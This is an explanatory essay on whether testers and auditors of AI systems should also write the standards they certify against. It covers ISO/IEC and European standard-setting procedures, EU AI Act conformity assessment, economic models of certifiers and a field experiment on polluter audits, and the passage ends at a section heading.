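# Whether the testers of AI systems should also write the standards they test against

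## How AI standards are written and how testing against them is paid for

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods against which people can check a product, a system or an organisation. Standards exist for plugs, boilers, child seats and financial audits, and since 2017 the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have worked together on standards for artificial intelligence. Testers, meaning here any body that evaluates, audits, inspects or certifies against a standard, make a living from that work, and some of them also help to write the standards. As background to the arguments about whether they should, this section explains how a standard is written, what it can contain and where the money for testing comes from.

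### From a legal duty to a certificate

Recruitment software, such as a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its maker will have to meet duties on such things as training data, accuracy and human oversight from 2 December 2027. (The date was 2 August 2026 until the EU amended the law in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported.) These duties are worded broadly. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", which doesn't tell a developer whom the data should represent or how to measure that. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an explainer from a British research institute, raises this example and asks whether representativeness is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral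 question.

A standard is supposed to turn such wording into steps that a developer can take and somebody else can check. The EU has asked the European standards bodies for a set of these standards. Once the EU has officially cited one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties that the standard covers.

Next comes the check itself. The trade's term for it is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The vocabulary distinguishes assessments by who carries them out. If the maker of the hiring program tests it, that is a first-party assessment. If an employer tests it before buying, that is second-party, because the employer has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest either. Which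 of these a company needs depends, according to ISO/CASCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), on the level of risk, the customer's demands, the independence required and the law. (CASCO is ISO's committee on conformity assessment.)

Under these definitions, a consultant whom the maker hires and controls still performs a first-party assessment, even if the consultant appears external. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and do not mention payment, so a laboratory that takes its whole fee from the maker can count as a third party.

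The result is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certificate if a third party does. A third party that issues certificates is called a certification body. Certification bodies in turn need accreditation, which is formal confirmation that a tester is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In the EU, a member state may also designate a tester as a notified body to carry out checks that EU law requires.

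Under the 2024 text of the Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of employment software such as the hiring program use "internal control", which means they check their own product and declare the result without a notified body. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must bring in a notified body if they have not fully applied the relevant standards. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring software, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough capable notified bodies.

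So a certificate for the hiring program would be voluntary. The maker might still want one, because a cautious employer may ask for it.

### What a standard can fix

What would such a certificate certify? That depends on the standard behind it, and four kinds of requirement are worth keeping apart.

A standard can specify what a system must achieve. For the hiring program, it might limit how far the success rates of two groups may differ. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, is an example. If the program passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. That is below four fifths, which counts as a warning sign of discrimination.

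A standard can also specify how to measure the result, including which applications to test, how many, how to sort applicants into groups, and what to record. In mature fields, these instructions get extremely detailed. The American standard for child car seats runs to over 18,000 words, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, and includes the temperature at which to wash the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). AI testing has few instructions this detailed yet. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warns that if a standard offers ways to measure a risk but no threshold, the public cannot assume that a company following it has the risk under acceptable control.

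Other standards cover how an organisation is managed rather than the product itself, for instance who is responsible for AI risks, how often management reviews them and what records it keeps. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main example for AI. A company could be certified to such a standard even if no outsider had tested its hiring program for bias.

Finally, a standard can set requirements for the testers themselves. ISO's standards with numbers beginning 170 do this for laboratories, inspectors, certification bodies and accreditation bodies. ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* lists their subjects as competence, impartiality and consistent operation. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for companies that audit AI management systems.

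The verbs in a standard also matter, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. NTIA points out that guidelines made of "should" statements do not amount to a compliance regime. It is hard to see how anyone could fail a test against them.

ISO and IEC want people who draft standards to keep three kinds of provision separate. Their guide, *Conformity assessment* (2026), lists these as requirements for the thing under assessment, methods for a particular check, and rules for running the assessment as a whole. Under the "neutrality principle", which ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers* explains, a committee must word its requirements so that the maker, the buyer or an independent body could each do the checking. A test method may set the procedure and the thresholds, but not who carries it out. A committee on hiring software, for example, could not just add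 a clause reserving the bias test for outside auditors. If it wants rules for testers, it must first consult CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. It must also put those rules in a separate document, or in a part that works on its own.

### How a committee writes a standard

SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, belongs jointly to ISO and IEC. Its members are countries, so a software company or an audit firm cannot join in its own name. Such firms work through their national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States, which is supposed to take account of all the relevant national interests before settling on a position. International associations can become "liaisons", which may comment and send people to working groups but have no vote.

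The ISO/IEC Directives, a rulebook shared by both organisations, set out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). Countries that take an active part are P-members and must vote; observers, or O-members, receive the papers and may comment. A new project needs the approval of two thirds of the P-members voting, and four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to provide experts. Whoever proposes the project also nominates its leader and should, if at all possible, bring a first draft. Bringing the draft gives the proposer a considerable advantage, because everyone else then works on that text.

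A working group drafts the standard. P-members appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent their country. The committee may appoint one member of the group as project editor to keep the draft and update it on the group's instructions; otherwise the project leader does this. The clause on editors requires them to set aside their national position but includes no similar requirement about their employer.

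When the working group agrees on a draft, the draft goes to the whole committee for comments, normally for eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership decides whether their opposition counts as "sustained".

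Two votes can follow, a twelve-week vote on the enquiry draft and a six-week vote on the final draft. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. All national bodies may vote in both, even those outside the committee, and each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

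Abstentions don't count, so if only P-members vote, "no more than a quarter against" already means at least three quarters in favour, and the two-thirds rule has no effect. That rule can affect the result when other countries also vote, because their votes count towards the quarter but not towards the two thirds. A vote against doesn't count unless it comes with a technical comment, so a country that dislikes a clause because it makes work for auditors would also need a technical argument.

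Writing a standard takes time. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, unless they grant it one extension of up to a year.

A private document is much simpler to produce. One company can write its own requirements for hiring software, publish them and test its customers against them without anyone else agreeing to them. It doesn't have to offer outsiders a comment period, a vote or an appeal, and it can change the text whenever it likes. This is not irregular, since under the official vocabulary the owner of an assessment scheme, meaning whoever develops and maintains its rules, can itself be a testing body.

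When the market urgently needs a specification, a committee may adopt an outside organisation's existing document as a Publicly Available Specification, which then appears under the ISO or IEC name. ISO cautions that such specifications do not come from a consensus process and should not serve as stand-alone requirements in internationally accepted assessment. A buyer who sees only the ISO or IEC name could easily mistake one for a consensus standard.

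### Who pays

The company under test usually chooses and pays the tester, even where EU law requires an outside check. Under the AI Act, a maker of biometric systems that needs a notified body "may choose any of the notified bodies", but a public authority takes that role for systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. Jacobs, Kuch and their two co-authors all work for Germany's national accreditation body.

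Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. According to European Accreditation, the association of these bodies, a tester must normally apply to the one in the country where it is established. A certifier therefore can't normally shop around for an accreditor the way a software maker can for a certifier.

A buyer can also pay for its own assessment, or a government can do the testing. NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, has tested commercial face recognition products since 2002 and published their accuracy, including how it differs by race and gender.

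Experts on standards committees usually receive no fee, and many attend because an employer sends them and covers their salary and travel. The Directives count the experts' time as part of the total cost of a standard, along with travel and the running of the offices in Geneva, which national bodies fund mainly through dues. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that people with the right technical knowledge usually already work in industry. A charity worried about unfair hiring software would have to find such a person and then pay for them to attend years of meetings.

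Standards bodies sell copies of their standards. NTIA calculated that the standards people cited in a consultation on AI accountability, published by ISO/IEC and the engineers' association IEEE, cost more than $1,700 in total. Some standards bodies also earn money from certification. ISO doesn't issue certificates, but IEC runs certification systems for electrical equipment. The British Standards Institution, which represents the United Kingdom at ISO, also has a business that certifies companies.

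### Capture by the tested and capture by the testers

Capture occurs when an interested party controls a rule-making process and bends the rules to its own benefit. In writing about standards, the concern is usually capture by the companies that have to comply. The NTIA lists industry's dominance over other participants among the main weaknesses of AI standards. If the makers of hiring software controlled a committee, they would probably choose a measure of bias that nearly every product passes, write "should" instead of "shall" where a binding requirement would hurt them, or specify a test with no threshold.

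Testers have a different stake, because they sell the test and do not have to pass it. If they controlled the committee, they might require a yearly audit where a single check would do, or a method that only their own tools can carry out. They might also set entry conditions for auditors that their competitors cannot meet. The neutrality principle rules out the most blatant version, a product standard that reserves the work for them, but it does not cover the separate documents on who is fit to test, in which testers have an obvious interest.

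Capture by testers and capture by software makers can be hard to tell apart in practice. An audit firm depends on fees from software makers, so its expert on a committee may end up arguing for what those clients want. If the result is a weak test, the software makers have captured the standard, even though an auditor wrote it. Asking who gains from a particular clause helps to distinguish the two. A tester's seat on the committee is not enough to show either kind of capture. ISO and IEC rules even encourage conformity assessment bodies to take part, where appropriate, in groups set up to judge whether a new field needs standards at all.

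## What testers bring to a standard and what they can gain from it

ISO and IEC have good reason to want testers on their committees. Testers tend to be the first to notice requirements that nobody can check, which are of little use in a standard. They also know roughly what a check costs and how products fail in use.

### What a tester would do with "appropriate accuracy"

A high-risk AI system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the AI Act's provision on the subject. The provision gives no figure and no method. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, work out what somebody has to decide before anyone can test for this. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. (As a medical device it would probably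 count as high-risk, and the accuracy duty would apply to it from 2 August 2028, going by the dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu.)

The obvious measure of a screening program, the share of its answers that are right, can be misleading. If 2 in every 1,000 people screened have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8 percent of the time but never finds a cancer. So a tester would also ask for recall, the share of melanomas that the program finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that turn out to be melanoma. Developers often merge the two into one score, but that makes it hard to see which kind of error the program makes.

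The result also depends on the test data. The program may do worse on photographs from an unfamiliar camera, or on groups of patients who are rare in the data. Ten photographs of one patient also show less about how it will do on new patients than one photograph from each of ten patients. Small tests are also much less precise. If a program finds 19 of 20 melanomas, its measured recall is 95 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 percent. If it finds 380 of 400, the range narrows to about 92 to 97 percent.

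Knowing how much work a test takes helps in writing a standard. To find 400 melanomas by screening the general population, a laboratory would need about 200,000 people. It would probably collect cases from skin clinics instead, and test on perhaps 400 people with melanoma and 400 without. That sample is suitable for measuring recall but gives a misleading figure for precision. If a program has 95 percent recall and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of people without melanoma, about 90 percent of its alarms will be correct in the laboratory's sample, but fewer than 2 percent will be correct in the general population. If a committee wrote "precision of at least 80 percent" without fixing the mix of cases, the same program could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

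A tester might therefore write the clause as follows, so that two laboratories could test a program against it and expect to agree: The program shall find at least 90 percent of melanomas, judged by the lower end of the plausible range. The test set shall contain at least 400 melanomas from different patients, photographed with several kinds of camera, and the maker shall not have trained the program on any of them. The report shall give the rate of false alarms among healthy people and separate results for each skin type.

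Whoever sets the 90 percent threshold has to weigh missed melanomas, which can kill, against false alarms, which lead to some worry and a visit to the doctor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call such decisions "techno-normative" because each one involves a judgment about which harms are acceptable. They add that the right threshold depends on the use. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than the dermatologist, while a lower threshold might be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. A tester can tell the committee how much harder it is to verify 95 percent than 90, but has no special authority on how many missed cancers are too many.

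A committee could also draw on testers' knowledge by calling them as witnesses and letting others draft the standard. It could get further expertise from measurement specialists. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". A public measurement institute could have pointed out the problem with precision, and it would have had no certificates to sell. Commercial testers are harder to replace as a source of knowledge about what goes wrong in ordinary jobs, such as which records clients never keep and which tests they have learned to game.

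### Four ways to profit from the text

A tester who drafts the melanoma clause could make money from it in several ways, most directly by requiring more outside testing. The neutrality principle would not stop a committee from demanding a new test after every software update. A maker that updates its program monthly would then need twelve tests a year, and might well hire a laboratory to run them. This requirement is defensible, because an update can break something that used to work. Whether it is excessive depends on how often updates change the results, and the testers on the committee probably know more about that than the other members.

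A tester could also write a standard that requires a method it already owns or sells. Suppose one laboratory has spent years collecting its 400 melanoma photographs. If the standard names that collection as the test set, rivals must pay for access or stay out of the market. The laboratory could even defend keeping the photographs secret, since makers who had them could train on them. To avoid this, a committee can describe how to build such a set or ask a public body to hold one.

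Testers may also gain from writing the rules on who is fit to test. *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) summarises a 1979 paper by Leland on licensing, with doctors as the main example. Leland found that a profession that sets its own quality standards is likely, though not certain, to set them too high. High standards protect patients from quacks, but they also keep out cheaper competitors. Testers are in the same position as the doctors when they write competence rules for testers. A rule that every lead auditor must have ten years' experience of auditing AI, for instance, would exclude nearly everybody in so young a field.

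Testers have the opposite temptation when they write requirements for the products they test, because they do not have to meet those requirements themselves. Suppose 100 companies make melanoma software, and 30 expect to pass a strict test while 90 expect to pass an easy one. A company that expects to fail has little reason to pay for the test, so at the same fee the easy standard brings in three times as many clients.

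Something must limit this, since buyers would eventually ignore a certificate that every product can get. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law article on certification markets, observes that legal scholars usually assume certifiers stay accurate to protect their reputation. But in the model in *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products and sometimes repels sellers of poor ones, who also pay fees. Beyond a certain point, a monopoly certifier's profit can fall as its reputation for accuracy improves, so it may deliberately make its certificates less informative.

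### Lizzeri's model of what a certificate reveals

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that decides for itself how much its certificates reveal, and shows that they can reveal surprisingly little and still sell.

In Guerra's account, the certifier first announces a fee and a disclosure rule, such as "we publish the exact quality" or "we publish only that the seller came to us". The seller, who has one product and knows its quality, then decides whether to pay. If the seller pays, the certifier learns the quality at no cost and publishes what the rule requires. Two buyers who cannot see the quality then bid against each other, which pushes the price up to the quality they expect.

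Let quality be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that the average is 1/2. Many sellers are easier to picture than one.

Suppose the certificate reveals exact quality and costs a fee F. A certified seller with quality q then sells for q and keeps q − F. Sellers with high quality gain the most from this, so there is some cut-off c above which sellers buy the certificate and below which they do not. Buyers can work this out. They conclude that uncertified quality lies between 0 and c, and they pay the average, c/2. A seller exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

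c − F = c/2, so c = 2F.

If the fee is F, a share 1 − 2F of sellers buy the certificate, so the certifier earns F × (1 − 2F) for each seller in the market. Fees of 0.2 and 0.3 each bring in 0.12. The certifier earns the most with a fee of 1/4, which brings in 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. At that fee, sellers above 1/2 buy the certificate, and the others sell for 1/4 without it.

Now suppose the certificate shows only that the seller bought it. If every seller buys one, certified products have an average quality of 1/2, and buyers pay 1/2 for any of them. The model has to assume that buyers take an uncertified product to be of the lowest possible quality, 0, and pay nothing for it. A certificate is then worth 1/2 to every seller, good or bad, so the certifier can charge 1/2 and every seller will pay. It earns four times what it earned from exact results, although buyers learn nothing from the certificates.

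The result depends heavily on the assumption about uncertified sellers, which Pollrich and Strausz (2023) state explicitly in their version of the model in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*. Since every seller buys the certificate, buyers never come across an uncertified product and can't find out whether they are wrong about it. If they assumed instead that an uncertified seller was average, they would pay 1/2 without a certificate, and no seller would buy one. The case with exact results doesn't need the assumption, because half the sellers go uncertified and buyers pay the average value of those products. So the result fits best where a missing certificate already looks suspicious, for example because large customers routinely ask for one.

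More generally, Lizzeri finds that a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Even this can be useful when some products do harm. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −2 to 1, where negative values mean harm. The average is −1/2, so buyers who cannot tell the products apart buy nothing. If a certificate shows only that quality is above 0, certified products are worth 1/2 on average, and buyers will pay that. The certifier can still charge 1/2 and keep the whole gain, but buyers can now buy products without risking harm.

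Pass-or-fail certificates are common. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on such labels, notes that certifiers like Underwriters Laboratories usually keep the exact test results confidential. This secrecy fits Lizzeri's model but doesn't prove that certifiers do it for profit. Energy Star, a US government label for appliances that use little energy, is also pass-or-fail, perhaps just because shoppers find that easy to read.

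A regulator could try to fix the problem through the fees. The certifier in the example hides quality partly because everyone pays the same fee, and poor sellers won't pay 1/2 for a certificate that exposes them. If it could charge each seller a fee equal to the quality it found, it could publish exact results and still earn 1/2 on average. But then it would earn more from better results, which is a reason to inflate them, and some reformers have proposed flat fees for credit ratings for that reason. Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier restricted to flat fees can earn just as much as before by making its certificates vaguer, but not if it is unable to adapt what it reveals to the fee. A regulator who controls the fees but leaves the certificate's content to the certifier may therefore get less informative certificates, which is a fairly strong argument for having somebody else write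 the standard.

Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers "can lead to full information revelation". In the example, a seller with a quality of 1 pays 1/2 for the uninformative certificate, sells for 1/2 and keeps nothing. If a rival offers exact results for 0.1, that seller keeps 0.9. Once the best sellers switch, the average quality of those who stay falls, so the next best have a reason to switch too. But competition doesn't always help. In *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a second certifier improves matters if each seller gets only one certificate, but may make them worse if sellers collect several. And a rival can offer a more revealing test only if the rules allow it.

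The model also takes quality as given, while real makers can improve their products. A certificate that everyone gets would give them no reason to. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when makers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal something to make the effort worthwhile. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier does raise quality in that situation, though not as far as it would rise if buyers could see everything. The extreme result, in which the certificate reveals nothing, is therefore unlikely where makers can respond, but a milder version of the problem remains.

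### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Lizzeri's certifier never lies, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did. They ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly emissions audit by an outside firm, which they chose and paid themselves. The rules for auditors were strict. Each team needed four people with degrees in specified subjects, had to renew its certification every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost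 around 40,000, so evidently some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
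- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air. Back-checks at the same plants found that 41 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

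Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished plants. It kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limits, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit.

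The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but they did not randomise it separately. They also warn that results may differ in other industries.

This is good evidence that how testers are paid and checked affects how honestly they apply a standard. It doesn't show who should write one, because the pollution limits stayed the same throughout and the auditors had no part in setting them. The back-checks could expose false readings only because the auditors and the colleges used the same fixed limit and the same standard way of measuring. If the auditors had been able to raise the limit for particles, they could have passed many more plants without falsifying anything, and the back-checks would have confirmed every reading. Random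 assignment and central payment might weaken the motive for writing a lenient standard, since clients could no longer reward it with business. But they would not deter a tester who wants to write its own method into the standard or keep competitors out.

### Four questions for each case

The cases in the following sections come from very different fields, and four questions make it possible to compare them.

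1. Who wrote the text? The formal author may be a committee of dozens, so it helps to know who supplied the first draft and which of the drafters sold tests.
2. Who paid the testers? In Gujarat it also mattered who chose them, because a plant that could replace its auditor could shop for a lenient one.
3. Could rivals test to the same text? If the standard depends on one company's data, tools or permission, no competitor can offer a cheaper or more revealing test against it.
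4. Who could overrule the authors? This might be a regulator, a court, or a committee on which other interests have enough votes. It only counts if they can change the text itself, since punishing a dishonest tester leaves a bad requirement in place.

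## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

Most of the detail behind the EU's rules for high-risk AI should eventually come from JTC 21, a committee that two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Its members are experts from industry, universities and civil society who join through their national standards bodies, as they would at ISO. Unlike an ISO standard, which has no legal force of its own, a JTC 21 standard can shift the burden of proof in a dispute over the AI Act.

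### From the Commission's request to a legal presumption

In an invented example, a JTC 21 expert proposes a clause that would require makers of hiring software to correct any program that fails the four-fifths rule. At that stage, the clause would still be far from having any legal effect.

The European Commission first has to request the standard. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, dataset quality, accuracy, human oversight and conformity assessment itself. The four-fifths clause would probably belong under datasets.

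A working group then drafts the standard. European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they don't vote or draft. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that there were seven of these observers in February 2026. Anyone can comment on the finished draft during a public enquiry. The national standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

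Even after that vote, the standard is only a private document. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The reviewers use a checklist, agreed between the Commission, CEN and CENELEC, which says a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. The four-fifths clause would do well on clarity, but a reviewer might reasonably ask whether "four fifths" is a technical detail or an interpretation of what the Act means by bias.

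The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. That should make it hard to add a rule about who may do the testing to a product standard.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite it. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the aims of the law and the committee has followed the correct procedure. If the reviewers preferred nine tenths to four fifths, they would have to persuade the committee or show that four fifths falls short of the Act.

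Citation gives the clause its legal effect. Under the 2024 wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a system that conforms to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's own guidance, this presumption moves the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the product breaks the law. The Commission therefore went a little too far when it told the Ombudsman that companies relying on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant". An authority could still act against a hiring program that passed the four-fifths test, but it would need evidence that the program was unlawful.

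The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. A maker that follows a clause on bias is not presumed to comply on accuracy or cybersecurity. Makers may prove compliance without following the standard, although the Ombudsman has observed that following the standards can in practice be the only way.

Governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. So there are several ways to stop a bad clause from having legal force, but a better clause has to come from the committee, unless the Commission writes its own text.

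### One standard cited, the others late

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises the development, documentation and maintenance of its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission had considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but decided that its purpose and concept of risk were too different from the Act's.

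The maker of the hiring program can use EN 18286 to show that it has the procedures the Act requires, but a company with good procedures may still produce a biased program. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything" therefore seems overstated.

The standard on bias is at an earlier stage. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the draft, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026. The standard should help determine how makers test for bias and what counts as fair, so a dispute about something like the four-fifths clause would fall under it. CEN-CENELEC also expect the set of standards to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among other subjects.

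The standards are well behind schedule. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a paper by the Council of the EU. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

The EU responded to the delay by postponing the legal deadlines. The July 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), gave stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, another 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028.

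CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 by shortening their procedure. They decided that an AI standard could be published after a successful enquiry, without the formal vote, and that a small group of experts could finish the most delayed drafts. Some leaders of the standards work protested.

They had a point, because the formal vote is when national bodies judge the text as revised after comments. ISO and IEC also let a draft skip the final vote, but only if it needs no technical changes after the enquiry. Suppose the enquiry draft of the bias standard said "four fifths" and the drafters changed it to "seven tenths" in response to comments. Without a formal vote, a national body that had approved the first figure might never vote on the second. A small drafting group also makes it more important to know who employs each member. But work under the old procedure had already missed its deadline,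 and without standards, companies would have had to decide for themselves what "appropriate accuracy" means.

### What Article 31 requires of testers

The AI Act has its own rules on the independence of notified bodies, the testers that carry out checks required by EU law. The European Commission's *Article 31* gives the text of these rules as amended up to 27 July 2026.

A laboratory that wants to become a notified body for face recognition must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The laboratory, its top managers and the staff who do the assessments may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and may not represent those who are. They also may not do anything else that might conflict with their independence of judgment in the work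 for which they are notified. This applies in particular to consultancy, so the laboratory can't advise a company on how to pass and then assess the result.

Paragraph 12 requires notified bodies either to take part in the European standards organisations, in person or through a representative, or to keep up with the relevant standards. A laboratory can therefore comply by sending an expert to JTC 21, by letting an association of laboratories represent it there, or by only reading the new standards as they appear.

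The paragraph therefore neither requires testers to write standards nor limits what they may do if they choose to. A notified body could draft the accuracy clause for face recognition, vote for it through its national standards body and then charge companies for assessments against it. Because the same article offers participation as one way to comply, a seat on the committee would not by itself show a conflict with the body's independence of judgment.

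If a face recognition company paid one of the laboratory's assessors to argue for a lower accuracy threshold at JTC 21, the assessor would arguably be representing a developer, which Article 31 forbids. The work would also look very much like consultancy. To enforce the rule, however, an authority would have to know who was paying the assessor.

Article 31 is a weaker safeguard than it seems, for two reasons. First, its ban on involvement in AI development covers the testing body, its management and its assessors, but doesn't mention sister companies. A large group might keep its assessors in one company and its consultants in another. Whether that is enough would depend on how strictly the authorities apply the article's general duty to safeguard impartiality. Second, the article applies only to notified bodies. An audit firm that sells voluntary certificates to makers of hiring software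 isn't acting as one, so the article doesn't stop it from advising the same clients or helping to write the standard.

### Standards on who is fit to test

Standards can also help a tester become a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, a tester that meets the relevant criteria in a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31 that the standard covers. This presumption about the laboratory's independence and competence works like the one the hiring program's maker gets about its software.

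Testers might use this through a rule like Section 2's example, which requires ten years' experience in AI auditing. If a cited standard included such a rule, an established firm could show that it met the standard and benefit from the presumption. A newer rival could still apply, but would have to convince the authority in some other way that its staff were good enough. That would put it at a disadvantage, and a cautious official might prefer the applicant whose file was easier to assess.

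The established firms would still need the committee to approve the rule and the Commission to cite it. The checklist's warning against requirements on competence isn't much help here, since a standard for testers is about competence. Reviewers would have to decide whether ten years was reasonable, and testers are most likely to have an informed opinion.

JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafts the standards on conformity assessment, risk management and quality management. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small and medium-sized companies. This is somewhat reassuring because small companies have good reason to resist expensive audits, but a convenor chairs the discussion and doesn't necessarily write the clauses.

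### Why a missing standard can be good for testers

The usual worry is that testers will write too many requirements, but the AI Act also gives some testers a reason to want no standard.

Under the 2024 text of Article 43, makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, check their own systems whether or not standards exist, except in biometrics. A maker of biometric systems needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the Commission specifications that take their place. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the maker needs a notified body for the restricted part.

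Suppose 40 companies make high-risk biometric systems for private customers. Without standards, all 40 have to hire a notified body. Once a complete set of standards exists, perhaps 30 of the companies apply it in full and assess their own systems, and the notified bodies lose three quarters of this work. EN 18286 isn't enough to allow self-assessment, because it covers the maker's quality management, while the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself, such as its accuracy and data. If the Commission cites no further standards before December 2027, the notified bodies will start with all 40 companies as customers.

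A difficult standard could have much the same effect as a missing one. If only 10 of the 40 companies can apply a demanding accuracy clause in full, the other 30 still have to go to a notified body, which can accept a different way of meeting the law. A tester on the committee could therefore gain from a strict standard, whereas in the voluntary market in section 2 an easy standard brought in more clients. The makers of biometric systems have good reason to want an early, easy standard.

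The 2024 text has a similar rule for products covered by EU safety laws. Some of those laws let a maker skip the outside check if it applies all the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can skip the check only if it has also applied the AI standards.

Testers have an incentive to delay the standards, but as a group they also have quite a lot to lose from delay. A testing firm can't easily sell a voluntary certificate for hiring software without an agreed text to certify against, and employment is likely to be a much bigger market than biometrics. Without standards, notified bodies would also have to decide for themselves what "appropriate accuracy" means for each face recognition system, and defend that decision if something went wrong. The problems that the Commission found in the drafts in February 2025, such as standards that didn't fit together, look like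 the ordinary difficulties of writing ten documents at once, and nothing in its account suggests that testers were holding up the work. The incentive is a reason to watch how notified bodies behave on the committee, but it isn't evidence that they have misbehaved.

### Who the members work for

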